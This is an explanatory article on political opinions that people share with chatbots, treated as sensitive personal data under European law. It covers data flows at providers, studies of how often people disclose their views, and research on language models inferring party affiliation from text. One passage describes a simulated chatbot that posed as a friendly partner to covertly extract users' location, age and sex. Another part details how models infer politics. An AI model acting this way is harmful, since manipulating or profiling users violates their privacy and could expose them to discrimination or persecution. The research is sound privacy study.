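# Political opinions in chatbot conversations as sensitive personal data

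## What counts as telling a chatbot your politics, and where does the information go?

A chatbot is a conversational service built on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. People use them to draft letters, plan meals and talk through worries, and some of what they type is about politics, such as how they vote, whom they blame for the rent or what they fear after an election. The company that runs the chatbot, the provider, receives everything they type and usually keeps a copy. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, data that reveal someone's political opinions are one of the "special categories" that organisations may not use unless a listed exception applies.

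The people who first drew up lists of sensitive data had files in mind. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, produced a data protection treaty in 1981, and its *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) gives payroll, social security and medical records as examples. Such files have fields, and somebody has to decide to add one for party membership, whereas a conversation has no fields. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, contrasts a chatbot conversation with a web search, where a query reveals a topic and little else. Someone might type "pension reform vote" into a search box, but tell a chatbot that her mother cannot live on her pension, that she holds the finance minister responsible, and that she has not told her husband she is changing party.

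### Three kinds of political disclosure

Political disclosure means anything in a conversation that reveals a person's political views or feelings. A user can state her views directly, as in "I vote Green". She can imply them through a task, such as asking for a letter to her MP opposing a new law, even if she says nothing about herself. A reader or a model could also infer them, for example by guessing her party from patterns in months of chats about other things.

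Researchers have had to distinguish stating a political view from asking for help. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used two language models to label user messages from 4.3 million public chatbot conversations, after checking the method against 3,000 hand-coded messages. The models could record a political stance only where users revealed a position, preference, grievance or leaning of their own. Praising or condemning fascism counted as a stance, but asking "What is fascism?" did not. Most of the political messages were practical, with information requests, drafting and document work making up 89.5% and opinion or argument 9.4%.

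Practical messages can still reveal someone's politics, though. Zu's scheme has a separate category for party business, which includes help with applications for party membership. Applicants can disclose a good deal without stating an opinion, although in a one-party state they may be applying more for their career than out of conviction. The line between seeking information and expressing an opinion is also blurry. One of Zu's sample messages, labelled as information seeking, complains that French expulsion orders are "almost never enforced", which many readers would consider an opinion about immigration. Human coders and the main model agreed on the purpose of only 64% of the messages that both considered political.

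This measurement does not cover political views that can only be inferred. Zu told the models not to deduce ideology from a topic, and an earlier screen had already excluded messages with no political content. That rule is sensible for a study of what people express, but it means that "no stance" describes only what the user said. Someone else might still be able to infer the user's politics.

Users often express feelings along with their political opinions, such as anger at a government, fear of a rival party or contempt for its voters. Zu scored these feelings separately, from 0 for a calm tone to 3 for hostile or dehumanising language, and found a correlation of only about 0.2 between how heated a message was and how extreme its position was. A user can hold a radical view calmly, or hold moderate views and be scornful of an opponent. A provider that records both opinion and feeling therefore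 learns more about a user than one that records only one of them. Christakis points out that voice recordings also capture stress and hesitation.

### One user, four messages

A fictional user makes the differences easier to see. Jana lives in an EU country whose constitutional court has banned a political party. She has an ordinary consumer account with a chatbot and, over half a year, sends it the following:

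- **The vote.** "I vote Green. Which coalition would suit me best?"
- **The programme.** "Summarise this party's election programme in ten points", with the document attached.
- **The everyday chats.** Dozens of exchanges about cargo bikes, lentil recipes, a landlord who will not insulate the flat, and songs for her choir. None mentions a party.
- **The brother.** "My brother has joined the banned party. I'm furious with him, and I'm scared the police will come."

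The vote is a stated disclosure and needs no interpretation. The programme request is at most a weak implied disclosure, because a supporter, an opponent, a student and a journalist could all type the same words. The everyday chats might allow a guess about the person's politics, but the guess might be wrong.

The message about the brother is awkward because it states the politics of a man who may never have opened the app and has not agreed to anything. If party membership is a crime, the message is also evidence against him. Jana is plainly furious, but her own politics are less clear. She may detest the party, or she may be angry that he has put the family at risk.

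### The path of a message

Christakis traced what happens next at five services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) using their policies, help pages and settings screens as of February 2026. These sources show what providers tell users and reserve the right to do, but Christakis did not audit the systems themselves. The main stages are similar across the companies, though the details differ.

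When Jana presses send, her phone sends the message to the provider's servers, creating the first copy, along with her account identifier, device details, IP address, rough location and the time. People who run an open model on their own computer avoid this copy and everything that follows on the provider's side, but they have to use a smaller model and put in some technical effort.

The model then converts the words into lists of numbers and uses these to calculate a reply. *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an expert report for the Council of Europe (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025), describes this step and warns that a system may extract or generate sensitive information, including political opinions, without the responsible company knowing. A chatbot would generate such information if, for example, Jana asked for holiday ideas and it proposed a climate camp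 "since the environment matters to you". The conversation would then contain a remark about her views that she never made.

The service saves both the prompt and the reply in the user's chat history. Several services offer a temporary or incognito mode that keeps a chat out of the history and out of training. The provider still keeps these chats for a short time for security and to detect abuse.

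The first record derived from a chat usually appears in the chatbot's memory, a feature that stores facts about a user or draws on past chats to shape later answers. From the vote message, the software might store a line as short as "votes Green". That line is in one respect riskier than the chat it came from, because someone can learn the user's politics from it without reading six months of text. Memory can also hold inferred preferences, so even the everyday chats could produce such an entry. Barberá and Popa-Fabre add that companies can use the stored interactions to improve models and develop products.

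Meanwhile, automated classifiers check the conversation for safety. These are models that sort text into types such as threats, fraud or extremism. Christakis summarises one such system described by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Specially tuned models monitor conversations in real time, and a second technique condenses individual chats into a summary of the whole account, to catch things like organised influence campaigns that no single message would reveal. Each check can leave a record, such as a flag, a numerical score or a summary. Jana's message about her brother, which mentions a banned organisation and the police, could plausibly trigger a flag. An extremism filter has to process political content, and it may label Jana's message "extremism" even though she wrote it out of worry for her brother.

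A person may read a chat because it was flagged, or because staff or contractors are reading a sample of chats for routine quality control. All five providers reserve the right to do this. Google and Anthropic unlink the chat from the user's account before reviewers see it, and Google then keeps the reviewed conversation as a separate copy. Even without the account link, a first name, a town and the local branch of a small banned party could be enough to identify Jana's brother. Users normally cannot find out whether reviewers have read a particular chat. Of the five companies, only Google prominently warns users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

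The provider may also copy the conversation into a training set, the text it uses to build or adjust later models. Training happens in periodic runs, so Jana's words cannot appear in a stranger's chat a minute later. After a run, though, traces of them may remain in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Christakis cites experiments in which A. Feder Cooper and colleagues got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel. A famous book is much easier to extract than a private chat, because the attacker knows the opening lines and can ask the model to continue. For someone like Jana, the copy in the training set is probably a greater privacy risk than the finished model.

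Deleting a chat does not erase all the data it produced. When Jana deletes a chat, it disappears from her history, and the provider ordinarily clears its working copies after a delay. Google keeps its reviewed copies even after she deletes the chat. Anthropic can keep the score from a safety check for years after the flagged text is gone, although the score is only a number and does not contain the conversation. No one can simply remove her messages from a model already trained on them, and switching off training affects only future training runs. Deleting a chat on the day it is written therefore tends to leave less data behind than deleting it a year later.

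### Why European law singles out political opinions

Most of these records are personal data, meaning information about a person whom somebody can identify, even without a name. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018), which accompanies the modernised treaty, explains that it is enough to single a person out, for instance by a device, a pseudonym or an IP address. Data become anonymous only when identifying the person again is impossible or would take unreasonable time, effort or resources, so replacing Jana's name with a random number does not make her data anonymous.

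The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, which for a consumer chatbot is usually the provider. A firm that only stores the data on the provider's instructions is a processor, and the controller remains responsible for what the processor does. According to its drafters, the treaty doesn't cover private people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, but it does cover companies that supply them with the means to do so. Jana can therefore talk about her brother without falling under the treaty, but the provider still has obligations towards him.

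Special category data are the kinds of personal data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, including data revealing political opinions, health, religion and ethnic origin. Utrecht University interprets political opinions in the broadest sense, well beyond party membership, in its guidance for researchers, *Special types of personal data*.

The idea of sensitive data is older than the GDPR. *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (Quinn and Malgieri, 2022) describes rules on it in Sweden and the German state of Hesse in the 1970s. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended the concept in its 1980 guidelines but doubted that any one list of sensitive data could be valid everywhere. In 1981 the Council of Europe included a list in Article 6 of its treaty Convention 108, published as *Automatic Processing of Personal Data* (1981). It covers racial origin, political opinions, religious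 or other beliefs, health and sexual life. The EU carried political opinions over into its 1995 data protection directive and then into the GDPR.

The 1981 drafters explained in the Council of Europe's report that whether data harm someone generally depends more on the context of use than on the contents. For a few categories, though, they wrote that the processing itself is likely to encroach on people's rights. They read "revealing" political opinions to cover activities that result from those opinions, which would include the brother's party membership. They also accepted that sensitivity varies with each country's law and society, so a sentence that is harmless in one country can be dangerous in another.

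Recent experience of persecution lay behind this. Portugal and Spain, two of the three countries that the report credits with putting data protection into their constitutions, had only just emerged from dictatorships that jailed people for their politics. The 2018 drafters named the dangers more directly, as discrimination and injury to a person's dignity or physical integrity. Discrimination is the reason given most often. It appears in UN guidelines of 1990, and the modernised treaty, the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+*, specifically requires safeguards against it.

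Elections are another reason to protect data on political opinions. According to the *Principles for a Fundamental Rights-Compliant use of Digital Technologies in Electoral Processes*, anyone who processes such data for campaigning or political advertising must apply additional legal safeguards. A secret ballot protects a voter from pressure because nobody can check how she voted. A stored message that begins "I vote Green" weakens that protection, and a campaign can use a record of her fears to choose which message to send her.

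Quinn and Malgieri distinguish two justifications for the special treatment of sensitive data, which lead to different results for chatbots. The first sees it as a means of preventing discrimination and similar harms. On this view, a provider that used Jana's message about her vote to answer her and then erased it would have done nothing the rules are meant to prevent. The second, which they find in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, holds that the right to privacy itself requires dedicated protection, whether or not harm follows in a given case. This view protects Jana more reliably, but it is harder to limit. As computers draw conclusions from ever more ordinary data, more of it becomes sensitive, and Quinn and Malgieri warn of an "inflation effect" in which the category loses its value. If everyday chats about cargo bikes and lentil recipes count as political data, so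 does almost everything people type into a chatbot.

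## How often do people reveal political views and feelings to chatbots?

The answer depends on what counts as political, which researchers define differently. Under Zu's broad definition, about one public chatbot conversation in 26 touches on politics or government, and about one in 220 contains a political opinion of the user's own. These shares are small, but OpenAI reported that ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so even 1% would be 180 million.

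### The political share of chatbot conversations

An early count was much lower. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to mark the sensitive topics in 5,000 English-language chats from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. Politics and religion together came to 0.7%, compared with 4.1% for health and 8.7% for hobbies and habits. The team was looking for topics that could harm someone if the wrong people saw them, so a request to explain a tax law would probably not have counted.

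Their work also showed that the software companies use to find personal data missed details such as drug habits and sexual preferences. The software looks for names, addresses and account numbers, so it might also miss a statement like "I vote Green".

Zu counted a message as political if it concerned real-world public power or governing. This included elections, laws, courts, wars, immigration and practical dealings with the state, such as a complaint to a public office, but not fiction or office politics. A small model first discarded messages with no plausible political content. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 then labelled the rest independently, and the main results use GPT's labels. A conversation counted as political if it contained at least one political message.

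The 4.3 million conversations come from three collections, and the way each conversation became public affects the results.

| Collection | How conversations entered it | Conversations | Political | Political conversations with a stated opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2023–2025 | Users of a free chat service agreed to publication | 3.18 million | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat, 2023 | Visitors to a site for comparing models accepted its terms | 0.99 million | 3.9% | 10.6% |
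| ShareChat, 2023–2025 | Users created public links to their chats | 0.13 million | 18.7% | 27.8% |
| All three | | 4.30 million | 3.9% | 11.6% |

ShareChat's users chose which chats to share, and a heated exchange about a president is more interesting to share than a corrected cover letter, so the high figure does not show that they talk about politics five times as often as other people. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat are closer to ordinary use, but their users knew that strangers might read their messages, and some may have held back. Others may have come because the service was free and did not require their own account. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspected that this would attract people with sensitive or forbidden requests.

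Much of the political material is mundane. In WildChat, government services and policy each made up about 19% of political conversations, while elections and voting made up only 4.8%. Longer conversations were more often political, from 2.6% of those with a single user message to 12.4% of those with eleven or more. The share was also slightly higher in authoritarian countries (4.0%), where a record of such conversations is more dangerous, than in free ones (3.1%). Zu suggests that people in authoritarian countries may use chatbots in place of censored or distrusted sources, but it may also be that only unusually political people go to the trouble of reaching a foreign chatbot.

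GPT identified 92% of the messages that human coders considered political. However, the coders judged that 23% of the messages GPT labelled political were not, and the software had already flagged most of these as uncertain. These false positives inflate the count. The initial screen for political content reduces it, because the coders found politics in 1.1% of the messages it discarded. The screen discards most messages, so roughly one message in a hundred could be political but missing from the results, which is a lot compared with a total of 3.9%.

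To find real political questions to put to different models, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5.4-mini sort 42,300 WildChat conversations from the United States for *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. It marked 1,493 of them, or 3.5%, as political. Zu's figure for North America is lower, at 2.3%, even though Aldahoul's definition was narrower, ignoring casual mentions and not listing everyday dealings with public offices. The samples also differ greatly in size, as Zu had more than 110,000 US conversations from the days around the 2024 election alone. In both counts, the share is a few per cent, but they should not be used for a more precise estimate.

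### What an election result changed

People disclose their politics more at some times than at others. Zu tested this using the 2024 US presidential election. Everyone knew the election date in advance, so people's chats could have changed gradually before it, but the winner remained uncertain until the Associated Press news agency called the race for Donald Trump on 6 November.

WildChat records the time and country of most conversations, which allowed Zu to compare those just before the call with those just after it. The method, called regression discontinuity in time, fits one straight line to the period before the call and another to the period after, giving more weight to conversations close to it. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at the moment of the call:

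Y = α + τD + β₁r + β₂Dr + ε

Y is the outcome, such as whether a political conversation contains the user's own opinion. The variable r is the time since the call, which is negative beforehand, and D is 0 before the call and 1 after it. α is the level just before the call, τ is the jump, β₁ and β₂ let the trend differ on either side, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The method assumes that the chats would have changed smoothly through that moment without the call.

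| Jump at the call (τ) | US users | Users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all conversations that are political | +3.9 points | +1.0 point |
| Share of political conversations with a stated opinion | +8.5 points | +1.6 points (not significant) |
| Share of political conversations with emotionally charged language | +6.4 points | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| Emotional intensity where users state an opinion, from 0 to 3 | +0.55 | −0.01 (not significant) |
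| Distance of the stated opinion from the political centre | +0.21 | −0.03 (not significant) |

People elsewhere also talked more about politics after the election was called, but only Americans became more opinionated and more emotional, so a worldwide glitch in the service or the labelling is an unlikely explanation. Stated opinions also rose by about 8.5 points in US conversations on political topics other than the election, so people were not simply commenting on the result. The increase stayed between 7.7 and 8.2 points when Zu varied the period from one to six weeks.

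The estimates for intensity and distance from the centre are less certain than those for stated opinions because they rest on only about 530 US conversations. The effects remained when Zu moved the cutoff six hours earlier, probably because many people could predict the outcome from the early returns. The method compares conversations rather than following individuals, so the same people may have become more outspoken, or different, more outspoken people may have started using the chatbot. Conversation length, language and the total number of chats did not jump when the election was called, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

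Under either explanation, a provider's logs from the days after a contested result will contain more opinions and more anger than an average week's. Those may also be the logs that a government or an employer would most like to read.

### What regular users leave on file

The public collections consist mostly of short visits by strangers. To see what builds up on an ordinary account, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each user donated their chat history for $5 after requesting it under Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The resulting dataset, InVivoGPT, contains about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 exchanges, where an exchange is one user message and the reply.

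The donors wrote these messages before they knew about the study, which removes the main problem with WildChat, but the sample has other biases. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and almost two thirds were under 35. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. People with dangerous secrets are presumably less willing to sell their chat history for $5, and donors could have deleted awkward chats first.

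GPT-4o found personal data in 22% of exchanges and 35% of conversations. The most common types were locations, family and friends, health and business matters, followed by "personal views and feelings", at 10.7% of exchanges. That label could cover political opinions as well as feelings about family. The labelling instructions did include political beliefs among the GDPR's special categories, but Karnam and colleagues give no separate figure for political opinions. The 10.7% is also hard to interpret, because the five most common types add up to almost 60% of exchanges, although only 22% contained any personal data. Either people typically reveal several things at once, or the percentages refer only to exchanges that contained personal data. In a check of 262 exchanges, GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched human judgement 79% of the time.

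The share of participants who revealed personal information rose from between 60% and 70% early in the data to over 90% after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The variety of what each person revealed also grew, from about 1.2 to 1.8 on Karnam and colleagues' diversity measure. They see this as a possible sign of growing trust. But part of the increase may come from heavier use, because a person who uses a chatbot more has more chances to reveal something at least once, even if she is no more open in any single message.

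The donors had an average of 461 conversations each. If Jana had the same number and 3.9% were political, as in Zu's collections, a provider might hold roughly 18 of her political conversations (461 × 0.039). At Zu's rate of 11.6%, about two of those would contain an opinion of her own.

This calculation mixes two populations. The 461 comes from committed users who had been active for almost two years on average, while the 3.9% comes mostly from casual visitors to public websites. Karnam and colleagues note that about 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation there. The estimate of 18 may be too low because longer conversations are more often political, and the donors' conversations averaged six exchanges, compared with fewer than two user messages in Zu's collections. The estimate would be too high for someone who uses her account mainly for programming.

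People also differ widely from the average. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 19% said that they discussed politics with it. If 19% of users had all the political conversations, they would average about 95 each. The real distribution is presumably somewhere between that and 18 for every user, since people who ask for help with a benefits form may not think of it as politics.

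### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Voting advice probably produces the clearest disclosures, because a useful answer depends on what the voter wants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a self-described liberal Democrat named Taylor who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral race and wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. She asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options, and Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass. A neutral question about the candidates would have revealed much less about Taylor, but it would not have led to that recommendation.

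It is hard to say how many people reveal political views or feelings to chatbots. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on the question. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63% were not comfortable using one to help decide which candidate to vote for. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of US adults used chatbots to get news and 10% for emotional support.

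In a poll that caucusai reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 21% of voters under 35 said they would actively seek information from chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65. In October, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described voters who used AI to research their ballots and even to choose candidates.

All these figures are self-reported and come from American polls. They measure how many people ask, but give little indication of how much each person reveals while asking. A voter may reveal almost nothing by asking for a polling station's opening hours, or a lot by listing her views on abortion, taxes and immigration to get a recommendation. Zu's chat data cannot show how much people reveal for the 2026 midterm elections, because WildChat stops in July 2025 and ShareChat in October 2025.

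### Why people tell a chatbot

Most people who reveal their politics to a chatbot are trying to complete a task. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in more than half of the conversations about job searches and email drafting, though few people set out to confide anything in them. People can reveal their politics in a similar way when they ask for help with a letter to an MP, because they have to give a reason for writing and a personal reason makes the letter stronger.

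A private chat also has no audience, whereas people on social media may state opinions to win approval or signal loyalty. Zu argues that this is why private chats are mostly practical. Consistent with this argument, Zu found that political conversations in ShareChat were 16.9 percentage points more likely than those in WildChat to contain a stated opinion, after adjusting for topic, purpose, length, language and type of model. This suggests that an audience encourages people to take sides, or at least that people prefer to share chats in which they have done so.

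The lack of an audience may have the opposite effect on views that people are ashamed or afraid to express. A chatbot will not gossip about users or shun them, and users who expect no judgement may be more candid. This is plausible for politics, but the evidence is indirect. In Karnam and colleagues' data, people revealed personal information in more than 35% of the exchanges in which they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. The most common subjects in the companion exchanges were role-play and mental health, so it is unclear whether people are as open about how they vote.

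Chatbots also invite disclosure by asking follow-up questions. About 60% of conversations in which users followed the chatbot's prompt contained personal data, compared with about 40% when users ignored it. The comparison is partly circular, because giving the requested information counted as following the prompt. Still, a question such as "Which issues matter most to you?" would be effective at collecting political opinions, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose.

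People may confide in chatbots even when they doubt that their chats are private. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails or social media posts. On average, respondents rated their agreement that their chats would stay private at 40, where 50 was neutral and 100 was strong agreement. Even so, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their finances. The respondents were more often Democrats, men and university graduates than Americans in general.

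The same people rated political views the least sensitive of the fourteen kinds of information listed, and 70% called them not sensitive at all. That may be reasonable for Americans who put candidates' signs on their lawns, but Jana's brother would probably answer differently.

Tran and colleagues also tested what makes it acceptable to pass chats on. Each participant judged 30 short scenarios that varied the recipient, the purpose, the kind of chat and the safeguards. Ratings of appropriateness fell by about 4 points out of 100 when people were not told about the collection, by 2 when identifying details were left in and by a little over 1 when the data was not anonymised. Whether the recipient was a hospital, a technology company or a government agency made no detectable difference. The average scenario scored only 38, so these effects are small compared with the general disapproval. The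 scenarios covered chats about work, relationships, health and legal advice, but not politics.

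## Can a model infer someone's politics from what they write?

Yes, though accuracy depends on whose writing it is and how much of it the model sees. Researchers call working out a personal trait that someone did not state "attribute inference". In the most detailed test so far, GPT-4o used posts from outside political forums to identify which of the two main American parties Reddit users supported, and was right about four times in five. Another model did much worse when it used Indian ChatGPT users' chat histories to guess how they voted.

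### Why language models need no special training

Researchers were predicting people's traits from Facebook likes, browsing histories and music playlists before chatbots, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. Each project first needed data on thousands of people whose traits the researchers knew, so that a program could learn which tastes went with which traits.

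A large language model learns most of what it needs to infer someone's politics during training. Its training text includes many people who mention their jobs, tastes, home towns and votes together, and to predict the next word well, the model has to learn which of these tend to go together. Anyone who can use the model can then ask it in plain English to guess a person's politics.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that language models can infer personal attributes from what people write. In one example, GPT-4 placed a Reddit user in Melbourne from a complaint about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there. The researchers gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place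 of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' own reading of the profile 85.5% of the time, from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. Nobody had asked the users themselves. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles, and they estimate that a model does the job 240 times faster at a hundredth of the cost.

Political opinion was not among the eight attributes. People often give away their home town in a single phrase, but they may not reveal a party preference that way, so political opinion needed a separate test.

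### Guessing Republican or Democrat

Lee and colleagues ran that test on two American websites. On Debate.org, two people argued for and against a proposition over several rounds, and users could name their party on their profile. The team studied the 3,511 debaters who had chosen Republican (1,776) or Democratic (1,735). They had written 22,265 arguments, in debates that the users who started them had filed under 23 categories such as politics, religion and music.

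Reddit profiles do not list a party, so the team inferred it from users' comments in two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. They sampled 1,000 people from each forum whose comments there had more upvotes than downvotes on average, reasoning that members upvote their own side. To check this, five of the researchers read 50 well-received comments without knowing which forum they came from. They guessed the side correctly 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote was correct 92% of the time.

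The team then collected up to 100 recent comments by each Reddit user from across the site and removed those from the two source forums. They combined each user's remaining comments in each forum into one text, which left 45,960 texts by 1,992 users. GPT-4o sorted the forums into the same 23 categories as on Debate.org.

The models were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that runs on a good laptop. The prompt told them to answer only "Republican" or "Democratic" and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. To get from single texts to a person, the team tried three methods:

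- **Majority vote** takes the party that the model named most often across a user's texts.
- **Confidence weighting** counts each guess in proportion to the model's confidence in it.
- **Maximum confidence** keeps only the texts with the user's highest confidence rating and takes a majority vote among those.

Suppose a model guesses a user's party from each of five texts. It answers "Democratic" for cooking (confidence 2), gaming (2) and films (1), and "Republican" for religion (4) and cars (4). A majority vote labels the user a Democrat by three to two. Weighting the guesses by confidence labels the user a Republican, because the Republican guesses have 8 of the 13 points. Using only the most confident guesses, religion and cars, also gives Republican.

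Lee and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each party. Precision (P) is the share of the model's guesses for that party that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the party's supporters that the model finds. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The scores below are averages over the two parties. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 because the parties are about equal in size.

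| What GPT-4o read | One text at a time | Per user, maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, politics | 0.711 | 0.750 |
| Debate.org, all other topics | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| Debate.org, other topics after a stricter filter | 0.608 | 0.670 |
| Reddit, politics | 0.776 | 0.829 |
| Reddit, all other topics | 0.606 | 0.799 |
| Reddit, other topics after a stricter filter | 0.578 | 0.722 |

GPT-4o could infer little from a single non-political text, with F1 scores of about 0.6 on both sites. Combining a Reddit user's texts raised the score from 0.606 to 0.799, close to what the model achieved with openly political posts. Most texts didn't help it guess a user's party, but one or two were often enough. Reddit users had 21 non-political texts on average, and the maximum-confidence method used only 2.4 of them.

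The team also trained conventional classifiers on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The best scored 0.612 per text on Debate.org and 0.579 on Reddit for texts on non-political topics. GPT-4o, which saw no labelled examples, did about as well on Debate.org and better on Reddit, and its lead grew when the team combined each user's texts.

### Which topics and words give people away

On Debate.org, the model inferred people's politics almost as well from what they wrote about religion (F1 score 0.742) as from what they wrote about politics (0.750). It also did well with science (0.698) and health (0.687), but much worse with sports, music, fashion and films. The ranking of topics was similar for both models and, to a lesser extent, on both websites.

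Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o was better at inferring people's politics from topics whose language resembled that of political debate (a correlation of 0.57 on Debate.org) and from topics that attracted many people who also debated politics (0.63). These two factors are hard to separate, because people who often argue about politics presumably use its vocabulary when discussing other subjects.

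The team averaged GPT-4o's confidence across the texts containing each word to find which words informed its guesses. "Penny", "foods" and "space" ranked low. "Tax", "abortion" and "climate" ranked high, as expected, but so did "Tesla" in car forums, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music. Democrats used some of the high-ranking words, such as "Rivian" (an electric car maker), far more often than Republicans did. Supporters of both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so the model must have relied on what people said about them.

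This means that people cannot hide their politics just by avoiding a list of political words, and that the signal changes with the news. Lee and colleagues drew their sample of Reddit users in September 2024, less than two months before a presidential election and in the same month that Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris. A model could have inferred much less from Swift's name in 2012.

### How far the result carries

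Some of the "non-political" texts were about politics. Lee and colleagues counted everything outside the politics category as general, but GPT-4o had put forums such as r/climateskeptics under science, r/AskLibertarians under philosophy and r/MarchAgainstNazis under society. When the team trained a separate classifier to remove texts that looked political, the Reddit score fell from 0.799 to 0.722. That classifier was weak on Reddit, with an F1 score of 0.673, so some political texts probably remained. For Reddit users, 0.72 is a more cautious estimate of what everyday posts reveal, and it is still well above guessing.

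The people in the sample were also unusually easy to classify. The Debate.org users had chosen to publish their party and liked arguing with strangers, and the Reddit users had won approval in a partisan forum. The study left out the many people who have mixed or weak views or do not vote. It also forced the models to label each text Republican or Democratic, even when the text had nothing to do with politics.

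Other designs let a model decline to guess. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026) classifies forum authors as left, right or unknown, and instructs the model to choose "unknown" when the evidence is thin. Chatbots sometimes decline without such instructions. In an example from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), a chatbot asked to describe a user's politics replied that it had no basis for a guess.

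The two-party format makes the task easier than it would be in most of Europe. Jana's parliament might have six parties, and the difference between a Green and a left-wing Social Democrat is much smaller than that between the average Republican and the average Democrat. Some American cues, such as talk about pickup trucks, would also reveal little about how most Europeans vote. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only English-language American discussion.

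The tests probably understate the risk because GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. Staab and colleagues found that accuracy rose with size, from 51% for the smallest version of Llama 2 to 66% for the largest. A newer model could pick up cues that GPT-4o missed, but it still could not recover an opinion that left no trace in the text. The scores may also be inflated, because Debate.org profiles were public and the training data may have included some of these users' profiles, with their party.

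### Chat histories instead of forum posts

Lee and colleagues studied public posts, which differ from private prompts. People on a debating site are trying to persuade someone, whereas most of the political messages in Zu's collections were practical requests. But a chatbot provider usually has more text per person. Karnam and colleagues' donors averaged 461 conversations each, while Lee and colleagues used at most 100 comments per Reddit user.

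For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT archives and fill in a survey about themselves. The researchers removed messages in which people stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and gave the rest to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. For 1,057 users, the model inferred country with an F1 score of 0.86, gender with 0.76 and age bracket with 0.51.

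In India, 212 participants had also reported their vote in the 2024 general election and donated their Google and YouTube histories. The model had to predict whether each person voted for the ruling party, the main opposition or another party. It scored 0.52 using ChatGPT histories, 0.46 using Google searches, 0.43 using YouTube searches and 0.29 using the videos people had watched. The model predicted votes best from chat histories, although the differences are modest for such a small group.

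The score of 0.52 is not directly comparable with Lee and colleagues' results, because there were three options and the researchers weighted each option by its number of voters. Whether 0.52 is a good score depends on how the 212 people voted. If 60% of them had backed the ruling party, a program that always answered "ruling party" would have scored 0.45. The filter did not target political statements, so the model may have been given some messages in which people said how they voted. Even so, it was often wrong.

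This result is much weaker than the one from Reddit, and several explanations are plausible. The model may know less about Indian politics than about American politics, choosing among three options is harder than choosing between two, and the participants were ordinary users, not partisans. There may also have been little political text to find, since only about one message in 190 across the donated archives revealed political views.

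A single chat can still reveal a lot about other traits. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from one conversation. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that such leaks can also accumulate over repeated chats.

A chatbot can also ask questions to get information that a user hasn't volunteered. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that posed as a friendly conversation partner while steering the talk towards the user's home, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot still got 59% of them right.

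### From a profile to a name

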